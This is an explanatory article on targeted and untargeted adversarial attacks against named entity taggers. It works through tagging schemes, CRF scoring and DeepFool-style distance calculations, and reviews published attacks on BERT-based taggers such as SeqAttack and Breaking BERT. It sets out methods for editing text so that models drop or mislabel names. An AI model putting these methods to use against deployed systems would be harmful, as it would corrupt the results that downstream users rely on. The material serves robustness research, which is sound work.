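# Targeted and untargeted adversarial attacks on sequence labelling

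## What a sequence labeller outputs and what an attacker can want from it

Sequence labelling assigns one tag to every word of a text. Its best-known form, named entity recognition (NER), marks names and sorts them into types such as person, place or organisation. Simoncini and Spanakis (2021), in *SeqAttack*, describe NER as a component of larger systems for information retrieval and machine translation, where a wrong tag can affect the system's later steps.

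An adversarial attack on a sequence labeller is a deliberate, usually small edit to the text that makes the labeller output wrong tags. An untargeted attack succeeds if the output is wrong in any way that counts, while a targeted attack must produce the specific output the attacker chose beforehand. By definition, a targeted attack can never be easier than an untargeted one under the same limits on editing. How much harder it is depends on the model and the goal, and for a single tag the difference is often moderate.

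### Tags and scores

Tjong Kim Sang and De Meulder, in *Introduction to the CoNLL-2003 Shared Task*, illustrate NER with a sentence about a U.N. official on his way to Baghdad. They ran a competition on annotated news stories, and later studies of attacks reuse its data. The data have four entity types: person (PER), location (LOC), organisation (ORG) and a mixed class for all other names (MISC). With tags, the sentence looks like this:

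| U.N. | official | Ekeus | heads | for | Baghdad | . |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B-ORG | O | B-PER | O | O | B-LOC | O |

The tags carry a prefix because names can run over several words. B marks the first word of an entity, I marks a later word in it, and O marks a word outside every entity. Ramshaw and Marcus devised these IOB tags in 1995 to mark noun phrases, in *Text Chunking using Transformation-Based Learning*, and used B only where one phrase directly followed another. *Representing Text Chunks*, by Tjong Kim Sang and Veenstra, calls that version IOB1 and the version with a B on every first word IOB2. For example, "Hong Kong Monday" contains two noun phrases and is tagged I I B in IOB1 and B I B in IOB2. The original CoNLL-2003 files use IOB1, so Baghdad is tagged I-LOC there, but the table uses IOB2.

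Four types with two prefixes each, plus O, make nine possible tags. For every word, the model computes a score, or logit, for each tag. The simplest tagger then outputs the highest-scoring tag for each word.

A conditional random field (CRF) scores whole tag sequences instead. It adds a learned number A for every ordered pair of tags, which rewards or penalises one tag for following another. If zᵢ(k) is the score of tag k at word i, the total for a sequence y = (y₁, …, yₙ) is

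s(x, y) = Σ zᵢ(yᵢ) + Σ A(yᵢ₋₁, yᵢ)

and the model outputs the sequence with the highest total. Exponentiating the totals and dividing by their sum over all sequences turns them into probabilities. A CRF is therefore a case of structured prediction, which Han, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Attack and Defense of Structured Prediction Models*, define as picking the most probable output from the set of all possible ones, when the parts of the output depend on each other.

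This dependence can stop an attacker's edit from changing a label. Suppose an edit shifts the scores for Baghdad to 5.2 for I-LOC and 5.0 for B-LOC. A tagger that treats each word alone switches to I-LOC. A CRF will normally have learned a heavy penalty for I-LOC straight after O, because that pair never occurs in IOB2 data, so it keeps B-LOC. Simoncini and Spanakis count CRFs among the traditional methods that deep learning has outperformed, though a CRF can also take its word scores from a neural network.

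In CoNLL-2003 scoring, an entity counts as correct only on an exact match, so a name with one word missing is wrong. *Breaking BERT* (Dirkson, Verberne and Kraaij, 2021), which attacks NER models built on the pretrained language model BERT, treats such cases more leniently. Its example is a sentence in which the Republic of China bought flowers. After the attack changed "bought" to "purchased", the model tagged "Republic" and "of" as O and "China" as B-LOC, which the paper calls a partial success.

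### What the attacker may change and see

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) defines adversarial examples broadly, as inputs designed to make a machine learning system produce wrong outputs. Most definitions also limit how much the input may change. *Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models* (Aldahdooh, Hamidouche and colleagues, 2021) writes this limit as ‖x' − x‖ < ε, where x is the clean input, x' is the altered one, and ε is the largest permitted change.

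That condition suits images, whose pixels can change by tiny amounts, but no word lies a tenth of the way from "bought" to "purchased". Han and colleagues describe one workaround, which shifts the word vectors by at most ε and then substitutes the real words nearest to the shifted vectors. Other researchers restrict the edits themselves. When Dirkson and colleagues attacked the context of a name, they allowed only synonyms with the same part of speech and discarded any sentence whose computed similarity to the original fell below 0.8. Simoncini and Spanakis capped the edit distance (roughly, the number of changed characters) in some of their attacks, and in another they capped the share of altered words at 40%. Let N(x) be the set of altered texts that such rules permit.

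The rules must also ensure that the correct labels stay the same after an edit, or are at least known. If an edit changes "Baghdad" to a person's name, the labeller is correct to tag it as a person.

Attackers also differ in what they can see of the model. The US standards institute, NIST (2025), defines a white-box attacker as one with full knowledge of the system. To craft edits, this attacker can use the parameters and the gradients, which show how each score responds to a small change in the input. A black-box attacker can only submit texts and see the output, which includes the scores in a score-based attack but only the final tags in a decision-based attack. Dirkson and colleagues call their method black-box, but it ranks words by their effect on the logits, so it is score-based and would not work against a service that returns only tags. Biggio and Roli (2017) add in *Wild Patterns*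 that every attacker has some knowledge of the model, because anyone who knows its task knows something about its features and training data.

### One tag

For a single word x, the correct tag is y and the model outputs the tag f(x). The attacker replaces x with some x' from N(x).

- The attack is untargeted if it succeeds whenever f(x') ≠ y.
- The attack is targeted if it succeeds only when f(x') = t, for a tag t ≠ y that the attacker fixed beforehand.

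Some definitions use f(x') ≠ f(x) instead of f(x') ≠ y. The two are equivalent when the model's original prediction is correct, so Dirkson and colleagues attacked only entities the model had tagged correctly.

An untargeted attack succeeds when any other tag scores higher than y, while a targeted attack succeeds only when t scores higher than y and every other tag. For example, if the scores for Baghdad are 7 for B-LOC, 4 for B-ORG and 3 for O (invented figures), with everything else lower, an edit that lowers B-LOC to 3.5 and leaves the other scores unchanged makes the model output B-ORG. The edit succeeds as an untargeted attack but fails as a targeted attack aiming for O, because O still scores lower than B-ORG.

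Attack algorithms differ in the same way. Aldahdooh and colleagues describe an untargeted attacker as minimising the probability of the right label, and a targeted attacker as maximising the probability of t. The context attack of Dirkson and colleagues is untargeted, because it tries to lower the right tag's score without favouring any particular wrong tag. It deletes each context word in turn, measures how far the right tag's score falls, and then tries synonyms, starting with the most influential words. If no synonym makes the model predict a wrong tag, the attack keeps the one that lowers the right tag's score the most.

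The relation between the two goals is a matter of set inclusion. Since t ≠ y, every x' with f(x') = t also has f(x') ≠ y:

{x' in N(x) : f(x') = t} ⊆ {x' in N(x) : f(x') ≠ y}

Every targeted success is also an untargeted one, so the smallest edit that produces a chosen wrong tag is at least as large as the smallest edit that produces some wrong tag. The two are equal for the easiest target, because whatever wrong tag an untargeted attack produces could also have been chosen as a target. Aldahdooh and colleagues mention a practical way to build an untargeted attack from this, which is to run several targeted attacks and keep the one with the smallest change.

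This argument applies only to the best possible attack under fixed rules. A particular search program may miss an easy edit that a differently aimed search happens to find, and the argument does not cover two attacks that face different limits or different sentences. In image classification, the field that Aldahdooh and colleagues review, targeted attacks needed larger changes and succeeded less often, which is consistent with the argument. Inclusion determines only the direction of the difference, and its size could be anything, including zero. If there are only two possible tags, ruling out one leaves the other, so the two kinds of attack coincide.

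### A whole sentence of tags

A sequence labeller outputs a list of tags, which can be wrong in many ways. The sentence about Ekeus has seven tokens, counting the full stop, and each can take one of nine tags, so there are 9⁷ = 4,782,969 possible outputs, of which one is right. An attacker's goal is easiest to state as a set S of outputs that count as success. The attack succeeds if f(x'), which is now the whole tag sequence, lies in S. The goals below run roughly from loosest to strictest.

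| Goal | What the output must show | Outputs that count |
|---|---|---|
| Any error | At least one wrong tag anywhere | 4,782,968 |
| Error on one chosen entity | Baghdad with any tag except B-LOC | 4,251,528 |
| Suppression | Baghdad tagged O | 531,441 |
| Replacement | Baghdad tagged B-ORG | 531,441 |
| Fully prescribed sequence | Every tag as chosen, for instance O for all seven tokens | 1 |

The counts include ill-formed sequences that no sensible tagger would produce. They also count outputs rather than edits, so a goal with half a million acceptable outputs is still out of reach if no permitted edit leads to any of them. The inclusion argument for a single tag still applies to sequences. If one success set lies inside another, the smaller set can never be easier to reach. Suppression and replacement both lie inside "error on one chosen entity", which lies inside "any error".

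Neither suppression's set of outputs nor replacement's contains the other, because no output tags Baghdad both O and B-ORG. Their order in the table rests instead on the claim that replacing an entity is usually harder than making it disappear. An attacker who wants "Baghdad" alone tagged as an organisation must also keep the full stop from joining it as I-ORG, which reduces the number of acceptable outputs from 531,441 to 472,392. This difference supports the claim only weakly, so the rest of the support has to come from the scores.

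Suppression is by the definition a targeted attack, with O as the target for every word of the name, even though the output leaves out something true and need not contain anything false. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* gives a parallel from malware detection, where the only error of interest may be a malicious program that is classified as benign. Similarly, someone who wants a name to get past a filter may have no use for a wrong entity type.

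In the table, the other six tags can take any value when the attack is on Baghdad. An attacker who wants to remove the entity label from Baghdad and leave every other tag unchanged has a much stricter goal, since exactly one sequence fits. If a study counts changes to other tags as failures, its attack can therefore move from the middle of the table to the bottom.

The choice of S can also change a headline result. On the CoNLL-2003 data, Dirkson and colleagues got the model to mislabel 36.3% of the attacked entities completely. With the same model and edits, the figure is 87.3% if entities that were at least half mislabelled also count.

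Their results also show how often an untargeted attack ends in suppression. Among the complete successes on CoNLL-2003, 47.4% were missed entities and 52.6% had the wrong type. The missed entities work out to about 17% of all entities in the attacked data. The best suppression attack under the same rules must do at least as well, since it could use the same edits. On the NCBI disease corpus, all the complete successes were missed entities, because the corpus has a single entity type and a wrong tag for a disease name can only be O. But the share of missed entities does not always fall as the number of types rises. It was 61.3% on W-NUT 2017, a set of online discussions with six types, which is higher than on CoNLL-2003 with its four.

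An attacker may also want the model to tag a non-entity word as an entity, for instance to tag "official" as B-PER. This goal does not fit on the scale because it starts from a word that is not an entity. It can be loose (some new entity somewhere) or strict (this word, this type), and both count as errors in the sense of the table's first row. Tests can easily miss these errors. Dirkson and colleagues checked only entities that were in the original text, and SeqAttack's scoring function gives false entities no weight, although each one lowers precision, which Tjong Kim Sang and De Meulder define as the share of the entities found that are correct.

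Ordered lists of attacker goals predate attacks on NER. *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (2015) names four goals: reducing the model's confidence, causing any misclassification, forcing a specific class, and forcing a specific class from a specific input. The survey *Adversarial Examples* (2018) ranks the same four by increasing complexity. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* treats "source-target" and "targeted" as two names for one goal, which is reasonable for attacks on an existing sentence because they always start from a specific input. These lists assume one label per input, so they don't distinguish between making the model mislabel one entity and dictating every label in a sentence.

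### Two words with two meanings

"Targeted" can refer to the input or to the output, and Biggio and Roli use separate terms for the two. "Attack specificity" describes which inputs the attacker cares about, and ranges from targeted (a specific set) to indiscriminate (any). "Error specificity" describes which wrong answer the attacker wants, and is either specific or generic. *Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization* (2017) introduced error specificity because, with more than two classes, "misclassification" doesn't specify which class the model outputs. Biggio and Roli warn in a footnote that other authors use "targeted" for specific errors. That usage has since become common, and the definitions for a single tag follow it.

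Despite the warning, publications still use "targeted" in different senses. *Divided We Fall* (2025) describes targeted attacks as those that degrade performance on specific inputs, and untargeted ones as those that aim at any misclassification. The first definition concerns which inputs are attacked, and the second concerns which errors count as success. NIST uses both senses in one document. A targeted evasion attack, which alters an input to a finished model, aims at a chosen class, while a targeted poisoning attack, which corrupts the training data, aims at a few chosen samples. In NER, Dirkson and colleagues use "target entity" for the one entity they attack, and they accept any wrong label for it, whether O or another type. Their attack is therefore untargeted by error specificity, and it appears in the table as an error on one chosen entity.

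"Entity replacement" is similarly ambiguous. As an attacker's goal, it means making the model output the wrong entity type in place of the right one. Much of the NER literature instead uses the phrase, or the shorter "entity attack", for a way of editing the input. *Context-aware Adversarial Attack on Named Entity Recognition* (2023) sorts earlier work by whether the attacker alters the names or the words around them. *RockNER* (2021) belongs with the attacks on names and uses a dictionary of 279,290 substitute entities, built from 7,433 originals. Dirkson and colleagues likewise swap a name such as "Japan" for another location and check whether the model still tags it as a location. The right type stays the same, and any wrong tag counts as success. If the model tags the new country O, replacing the entity in the input has caused a suppression in the output.

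## The cost of each goal, calculated for a two-word place name

Replacing an entity usually costs an attacker more than making it disappear, and the number of acceptable outputs hardly explains why. The scores explain it better, and a name of two words is enough to show how. Suppose a tagger correctly marks "New York" as a place, with these invented scores:

| Word | Place | Organisation | O |
|---|---|---|---|
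| New | 4 | 2 | 3.2 |
| York | 4.5 | 2 | 2.5 |

"Place" means B-LOC on the first word and I-LOC on the second, and "organisation" means B-ORG and I-ORG. The example ignores all other tags. Each word gets its highest-scoring tag, and the attacker can change each of the six scores separately. The cost of an attack is the Euclidean length of the change (the square root of the sum of the squared changes). A tie counts as success because an arbitrarily small further change can break it in the attacker's favour.

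For the word "New", the place label scores 0.8 higher than O. Lowering the place score by 0.8 would close the gap with a change of length 0.8. Lowering it by 0.4 and raising the O score by 0.4 also closes the gap, but the Euclidean length of that change is only √(0.4² + 0.4²) ≈ 0.57. An even split is always the smallest change that makes two scores tie, so closing a gap of g takes a change of length g/√2.

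### The distance to one boundary

Attackers normally can't change the scores directly, so they change the model's input x, which changes the scores. In a linear model, each tag k has a list of weights w_k and a constant b_k, and its score is s_k = w_k · x + b_k. The decision boundary between the right tag y and another tag t is the set of inputs where s_y = s_t, and in a linear model it is flat.

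Moving the input by r changes the lead of y over t by (w_y − w_t) · r. For a movement of fixed length, the lead shrinks fastest when r points directly against w_y − w_t, and it then shrinks by ‖w_y − w_t‖ for every unit travelled. To use up the whole lead, the attacker has to travel

d(y, t) = (s_y − s_t) / ‖w_y − w_t‖

The denominator measures how differently the two scores respond to the input. If two tags have similar weights, most edits raise or lower both scores together, so closing even a small lead takes a large edit. The tag with the second-highest score is therefore not always the nearest. A lead of 0.8 over one tag, with a denominator of 0.4, gives a distance of 2, while a lead of 2 over another, with a denominator of 2, gives a distance of 1.

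In the "New York" example, the input is the list of scores itself, so each tag has a weight of 1 on its own score and 0 on the others. The denominator is therefore √2 for every pair of tags, and the formula reduces to g/√2.

### Leaving one region and reaching another

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, built an attack on image classifiers around this distance. In a linear model, the decision region of y is a polyhedron whose faces are pieces of the boundaries with other classes. An untargeted attacker only has to get out, and the shortest way out is through the nearest face:

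untargeted cost = the smallest d(y, t) over all t ≠ y

This is exact for a linear model. The attacker can't cross another boundary before reaching the nearest one, because that other boundary would then be nearer. So at the nearest boundary, y still has the top score, now tied with t.

A targeted attacker has to get into the region of t, which means satisfying one inequality for every rival tag:

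s_t ≥ s_k for every k ≠ t

With nine tags, t must satisfy eight such inequalities, only one of which involves y. A targeted attack therefore needs a perturbation of at least d(y, t), and a larger one if a third tag still scores above t at the nearest point of the boundary. The bound is exact for the nearest tag, so the smallest perturbation for an untargeted attack is the same size as the smallest across all targeted attacks.

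Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, leave untargeted attacks out of their experiments because they consider such attacks a faster but often less accurate substitute for trying every target. They report results for the easiest target, the hardest target and one picked at random.

Some accounts of DeepFool blur the difference between leaving the original class and reaching a chosen one. The review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) describes the method as turning a handwritten 4 into a 3 by crossing the boundary between those two digits. The input in its illustration does become a 3, but crossing that boundary produces a 3 only if no other digit scores higher at the crossing. *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016) lists DeepFool as unusable for targeted attacks, but *Extending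 Adversarial Attacks to Produce Adversarial Class Probability Distributions* (2020) obtains a targeted variant by moving the input towards the chosen class at every step, instead of towards the nearest one.

### Any error, suppression and replacement

The four distances from place to its rivals in the example are:

| Word | To O | To organisation |
|---|---|---|
| New | 0.8/√2 ≈ 0.57 | 2/√2 ≈ 1.41 |
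| York | 2/√2 ≈ 1.41 | 2.5/√2 ≈ 1.77 |

An untargeted attack succeeds if either word gets a wrong tag, so it has the lowest cost in the table. That cost is 0.57, for changing the tag on "New" to O.

Suppression needs O on both words. The two changes affect different scores, so their squares add:

√(0.8²/2 + 2²/2) = √(0.32 + 2) = √2.32 ≈ 1.52

At the two ties, place and O both score 3.6 on "New" and 3.5 on "York", well above organisation at 2, so no third tag interferes. The squared sizes of the two perturbations add, so the word that needs the larger change dominates the total. "York" accounts for 2 of the 2.32, and an attacker who can already change its tag needs only a slightly larger perturbation to change "New" as well.

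To replace the place with an organisation, an attack must also raise the organisation score above that of a third tag, O. On "New", the smallest change that ties place and organisation puts both at 3, at a cost of 1.41. But O is still at 3.2, so the model outputs O. A targeted version of DeepFool that used only the gap between place and organisation would get stuck here, because that gap is zero while O still has the highest score.

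To make organisation the top label, the attacker must raise its score to m and lower the scores for place and O to m. The squared cost is (4 − m)² + (m − 2)² + (3.2 − m)², which is smallest when m is the average of the three scores, 9.2/3 ≈ 3.07. Place then falls by 0.93, organisation rises by 1.07 and O falls by 0.13, so the squared cost is 2.03 and the cost is 1.42.

The extra cost due to O is tiny here, but it grows as O gets closer to place. With O at 3.9 instead of 3.2, the cost would be 1.59, while the distance to the boundary between place and organisation would still be 1.41.

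On "York", place and organisation meet at 3.25. O is at 2.5 and plays no part, so the squared cost is 2.5²/2 = 3.125. Together:

√(2.027 + 3.125) = √5.152 ≈ 2.27

Replacement therefore requires a perturbation about one and a half times as large as suppression does, and four times as large as causing any error does. The second ratio is partly due to the length of the name. If every word's tag is equally hard to change, changing all n tags requires a perturbation √n times as large as changing one, while the perturbation needed to cause any error stays the same. For a four-word name, this alone makes the perturbation for replacement twice as large as for any error, even if the chosen tag is the closest rival on every word.

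### Exchanging two columns

None of this depends on O being a special tag. Swapping the organisation and O scores on both words gives "New" 4 for place, 3.2 for organisation and 2 for O, and gives "York" 4.5, 2.5 and 2. The calculation is then the same with the two tag names exchanged.

| Goal | Original scores | Organisation and O exchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Any error | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Suppression | 1.52 | 2.27 |
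| Replacement by an organisation | 2.27 | 1.52 |

Suppression is therefore easier than replacement only where O is the close competitor. An exchange on "York" alone makes the two goals almost equally hard, at 1.86 for suppression and 2.01 for replacement.

A tagger may score O (not a name) just below the correct type when a word is unfamiliar. For a city that shares its name with a football club, the tagger may give O a low score but score location and organisation almost equally. In Dirkson and colleagues' results on CoNLL-2003, slightly more than half of the complete successes produced a wrong type rather than O, so O can't have been the easiest wrong answer every time.

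"Replacement" also covers several goals. An attacker who accepts any wrong entity type can choose the one that is easiest to produce, but an attacker who wants a particular type can't. These goals are the same in the example, which has only one wrong type, but CoNLL-2003 has three wrong types for every entity. Whether suppression or replacement is easier can therefore depend on whether the attacker specifies the type.

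### When only one of the two words flips

The easiest error to cause, at 0.57, changes "New" to O and leaves "York" as I-LOC. Exact-match scoring counts this as a full mistake, but "York" is still tagged as part of a place. In IOB1 the output is a place called York, so an attacker who wanted to hide the name has only shortened it. In IOB2 the pair is ill-formed, and the outcome depends on how the next program handles it. Changing only "York" takes 1.41 and leaves "New" as a well-formed one-word place.

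A CRF's penalties make some of these half-changes much harder to produce, though not impossible. In *Neural Architectures for Named Entity Recognition*, Lample, Ballesteros and colleagues (2016) added a CRF to a neural tagger but kept ill-formed sequences among the possible outputs, so an attacker could still produce one with a large enough change.

Suppose the CRF deducts 5 points for every ill-formed pair and adds nothing for the others. The main candidates then have these totals:

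| New | York | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Place | Place | 8.5 |
| Place | O | 6.5 |
| O | O | 5.7 |
| Organisation | Organisation | 4.0 |
| O | Place | 7.7 − 5 = 2.7 |

The boundary formula also applies to whole sequences. If two sequences differ on m words, the attacker can spread the change over 2m scores, and the distance to the boundary is the gap between the sequences' total scores divided by √(2m). Transition scores can increase or reduce the gap, but the attacker can't change them, so they don't affect the denominator.

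The cost of O followed by place, which was previously low, is now (0.8 + 5)/√2 ≈ 4.10. The lowest cost is now 2.8/2 = 1.40, for O on both words, slightly below the 1.41 for place followed by O. Replacement has a cost of 4.5/2 = 2.25, and no third sequence interferes with replacement or suppression.

The smallest score change that causes any error has risen from 0.57 to 1.40, as expected for a model that resists inconsistent tags. Less predictably, both targeted goals now need slightly smaller changes, with suppression down from 1.52 to 1.40 and replacement from 2.27 to 2.25. Suppression is now the same attack as the untargeted one, and it moves each of the four place and O scores by 0.7. "York" then scores only 3.2 for O against 3.8 for place, so it would still be tagged as a place if it stood alone. But "New" is now tagged O, and the penalty on O followed by I-LOC causes "York" to be tagged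 O as well.

These effects depend on the transition scores the model has learned. A reward of 1 for B-LOC followed by I-LOC would widen the gap to O on both words from 2.8 to 3.8 and raise the perturbation needed for suppression to 1.90, more than without a CRF. A full tagger can also tag "York" B-LOC after an O, which is well-formed, so if B-LOC scores high on "York", a small perturbation can again cause an error.

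Lample and colleagues used IOBES, which extends IOB by marking the last word of an entity and giving one-word entities their own tag. In IOBES, tagging "New" as the beginning of a place and the next word as O is also ill-formed, so a CRF would learn to penalise both half-changes. They saw no significant gain in accuracy over IOB, but they didn't test the schemes under attack.

### What a real network changes

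The example assumes that the boundaries between classes are flat, that each score can change separately, and that changes can be any size. None of this is true of a neural tagger that reads words. Its input also has hundreds or thousands of dimensions, which by itself can let an attack reach many more classes.

The boundaries in a neural network are curved, so DeepFool treats the network as linear around the current input, steps to the nearest of the resulting flat boundaries, and repeats from there until the label changes. It then enlarges the whole change by 2% to get clear of the boundary. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues point out that the procedure is greedy and may miss the smallest change. On the four smaller image networks where they could compare it with a much slower optimisation method, DeepFool's changes were slightly smaller, for instance 2.3% of the image's length rather than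 2.4%. For GoogLeNet, a large network, DeepFool's average change was 0.19%.

Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, prove a distance within which no attack can succeed. They keep the lead of y over t in the numerator and replace ‖w_y − w_t‖ with the lead's steepest slope near the input. The lead can't shrink faster than that, so the result is a lower bound on the distance an attack needs. For a targeted attack they use the value for the target class, and for an untargeted attack the smallest value over all other classes. The targeted bound still ignores third classes, as d(y, t) does. In practice they estimate the steepest slope from sampled gradients, which can miss the steepest point, so their score only estimates the guaranteed distance.

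The boundary's curvature probably matters more for targeted attacks. *A geometry-inspired decision-based attack* (Liu, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2019) relies on the boundary being nearly flat close to an adversarial example. Its targeted version starts from an image of the target class, which may be far from the original, and no longer treats the boundary between the two as flat. The formula is therefore most reliable for the nearest tag and less reliable for a distant tag that an attacker may have chosen.

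The scores don't move separately either. In the tagger of Lample and colleagues, every word's scores depend on the words to its left and right, so an edit that affects "New" also affects "York". In a linear model, this replaces the sum of squares with a formula that depends on direction. Let d₁ and d₂ be the distances to O for the two words, and ρ the cosine of the angle between the two shortest pushes. If neither push alone does both jobs, and organisation stays out of the way, suppression costs

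√((d₁² + d₂² − 2ρd₁d₂) / (1 − ρ²))

When the two pushes are at right angles, ρ is 0 and the cost is 1.52, as before. If they lie within about 66 degrees of each other, the push that changes the label of "York" also changes the label of "New", and suppression costs 1.41. At 120 degrees the pushes partly cancel, and the cost rises to 2.04. Shared context can therefore lower or raise the cost of a targeted attack, and we can't tell which from the scores alone.

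Song, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Multi-Label Adversarial Perturbations*, faced the same difficulty with images that have several yes-or-no labels. Their untargeted attack needs only one wrong label, while their targeted attack must flip every label in one chosen set and preserve every label in another. They look for the smallest change that satisfies all these conditions, using a version of DeepFool that treats the network as linear at each step. The search may not converge, so they cap the number of steps and keep the attempt that meets the most conditions. Targeting tags is harder because a chosen tag must score higher than every other tag, whereas flipping a yes-or-no label requires satisfying only one inequality.

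Finally, an attacker who edits text can only move from one word's vector to another's. Meng and Wattenhofer (2020), in *A Geometry-Inspired Attack for Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples*, used DeepFool on classifiers that give a whole text one label. They compute the point on the decision boundary nearest to the text's vector, then try synonyms of an influential word and keep the one that moves the vector furthest in that direction. If the label hasn't changed, they go on to the next word.

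Replacing one word can move a text much further than necessary or not far enough to cross the boundary. In a news story about a murderer's execution, replacing "killer" with "slayer" moved the text from 1.59 on one side of the boundary to 1.60 on the other, twice as far as necessary. In a film review, replacing "save" with "preserve" only reduced the distance to the boundary from 0.56 to 0.25, so the attack had to replace another word. On a news dataset with four topics, about 13% of the attacks failed because none of the synonym sequences the method tried moved the text across the boundary.

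An untargeted attacker can overshoot a decision boundary as long as the output is still wrong. The "slayer" edit changed a story's predicted label from world news to sports, but any other wrong label would have served as well. A targeted attacker needs a word that moves the input into the region for one particular label, and an edit that crosses the right boundary can still end up in the wrong region.

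## An untargeted test of a name tagger

Most published attacks on name taggers are untargeted, which is easier because the attacker accepts any wrong tag and doesn't have to reach a particular decision region. SeqAttack, software that Simoncini and Spanakis released in 2021, is a useful example because its formula for rating an edit shows exactly which errors count. Its results are now mainly of historical interest because they describe BERT-base, a small model by current standards, but its way of counting errors is still common.

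### How SeqAttack rates an edit

SeqAttack extends TextAttack, a library for attacking classifiers that give a whole text one label. Every attack in the library needs a goal function, which is a number that the search tries to raise by editing the text. For a classifier, this number is 1 minus the probability of the right label. A tagger has a right tag for every token, so Simoncini and Spanakis give each token i a value gᵢ:

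- gᵢ = 0 if the right tag is O.
- gᵢ = 1 − pᵢ if the right tag is an entity tag and the model still outputs it, where pᵢ is the probability of that tag.
- gᵢ = 1 if the right tag is an entity tag and the model outputs any other tag.

The score of an edited text is the sum of these values divided by the number of entity tokens, so it lies between 0 and 1 however many names the text contains.

Suppose "New York" is the only name in a sentence, and the tagger gives the right tags a probability of 0.8 on "New" and 0.9 on "York". The score is (0.2 + 0.1)/2 = 0.15. An edit that lowers the two probabilities to 0.6 and 0.7 raises the score to 0.35, so the search can make progress before any tag changes. If another edit makes the tagger label "New" as O and give the right tag for "York" a probability of 0.8, the score is (1 + 0.2)/2 = 0.6. The score would be the same if the tagger labelled "New" as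 an organisation or a person.

Words outside names always have the value 0, so the search gains nothing when the model wrongly tags one as an entity. Simoncini and Spanakis justify this by saying that the CoNLL-2003 metrics cover only the true entities, which is true of recall (the share of true entities that the model finds) but not of precision.

They also define a strict version of the function, which gives no score when a token only switches between the B and I tags of the same type. In their example, changing two numbers in a text makes the model tag "Caen", an organisation, as I-ORG instead of B-ORG. Only the plain function counts this as an error. The strict rule is sensible here, because the model still treats Caen as an organisation. It would be less sensible if another organisation came directly before Caen, since I-ORG would then join the two into one name.

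### One wrong name is enough

For the main experiment, Simoncini and Spanakis fine-tuned BERT-base on CoNLL-2003 and attacked 256 test samples in which the model originally got at most 10% of the entities wrong. Each attack used the strict function and was limited to 120 seconds and 512 queries (runs of the model) per sample. It succeeded if the model got at least one entity wrong.

| Attack | May it edit names? | Success rate | Entities wrong in successful samples | Tokens changed |
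|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepWordBug, edit distance up to 5 | Yes | 78% | 64% | 24% |
| DeepWordBug, edit distance up to 5 | No | 27% | 24% | 18% |
| DeepWordBug, edit distance up to 30 | No | 30% | 23% | 21% |
| BERT-Attack | No | 44% | 20% | 22% |
| CLARE | No | 37% | 56% | 70% |

DeepWordBug swaps, replaces, deletes or inserts characters. BERT-Attack replaces whole words with suggestions from a language model, and CLARE can also insert words. Simoncini and Spanakis attribute DeepWordBug's 78% success rate to the fact that it could alter the names themselves. When they protected the names, the success rate fell to 27%, and raising the allowed edit distance from 5 to 30 increased it only to 30%.

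The success rate and the share of wrong entities measure very different amounts of damage. BERT-Attack succeeded on 44% of the samples but left four out of five entities in those samples correct. One error is easier to cause than many because the attacker only has to change the tag of the most vulnerable name in the text. If an attack had an independent 20% chance of changing each name's tag, a text with five names would contain at least one error 67% of the time and five errors 0.03% of the time. Names in a real sentence aren't independent, since they share a context and the attacker's limited number of edits, but at least one error is still more likely than five.

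Multiplying the success rate by the share of wrong entities gives a rough estimate of the damage across all samples. It comes to 50% of entities for DeepWordBug when it may edit names, 9% for BERT-Attack and 21% for CLARE. These estimates roughly agree with the recall that Simoncini and Spanakis report on the attacked texts, which is 49%, 88% and 81%. BERT-Attack beats CLARE if one wrong entity is enough, but CLARE causes about twice as many errors, and it changes 70% of the tokens to do so.

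Their results also suggest that the attacks caused errors which the scoring function ignores. They list an "accuracy" for each attack that appears to be precision, because combining it with recall reproduces the reported F1 scores (F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall). For BERT-Attack, this figure is 72% and recall is 88%. So for every 100 true entities, the model found 88, missed 12, and output about 122 entities in total, of which 34 were wrong. Even if each missed entity left one wrong entity in its place, the other 22 must be extra fragments of the missed names or entities predicted where there were none.

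### The same function with a chosen output

Two changes would turn SeqAttack's function into one for targeted attacks. The attacker picks a name and a wanted tag tᵢ for each of its tokens, and the value of a token becomes

- the probability of tᵢ, as long as the model outputs some other tag, and
- 1, once the model outputs tᵢ.

The score is the average over the tokens of the chosen name, and the attack succeeds only when the score reaches 1. To suppress the name, the attacker sets every target tag tᵢ to O. To make the tagger label "New York" as an organisation, the attacker sets the target tags to B-ORG and I-ORG. If the rest of the output must stay the same, the attacker must also reject every edit that changes another tag.

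With invented probabilities for place, organisation and O, in that order, the three functions rate the same edits very differently:

| Output after the edit | "New" | "York" | SeqAttack | Suppression | Replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both words place (no edit) | 0.80, 0.05, 0.15 | 0.90, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| "New" O, "York" place | 0.30, 0.10, 0.60 | 0.80, 0.10, 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.10 |
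| Both words O | 0.20, 0.10, 0.70 | 0.30, 0.10, 0.60 | 1 | 1 | 0.10 |
| Both words organisation | 0.30, 0.60, 0.10 | 0.30, 0.60, 0.10 | 1 | 0.10 | 1 |

SeqAttack's function gives the last two edits the same score, although an attacker who wanted one of them would have no use for the other. SeqAttack's results also count the second row as a success, because the name is no longer complete.

The 78% combines missing names, names of the wrong type and names with wrong boundaries. Simoncini and Spanakis don't report how many there were of each, so the reported rates measure neither suppression nor replacement. A search aimed at O might succeed less than 78% of the time, because it has fewer acceptable outputs, but these figures aren't enough to calculate the difference.

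### Better-chosen words, the same test

Jin, Vinzamuri and colleagues, in *Adversarial Named-Entity Recognition with Word Attributions and Disentanglement*, also count an attack as successful if the tagger gets at least one name wrong, but they choose the words to edit more carefully. They use gradients to rank words by their influence on the output, which requires white-box access. On CoNLL-2003, this ranking put context words at the top 98.9% of the time, although they make up only 83.2% of the words. Jin and colleagues therefore trained a small network to separate the vectors of names from those of context words. With this network, context words ranked at the top 81.3% of the time, and the success rate of attacks limited to one changed word rose from 25% to 36%.

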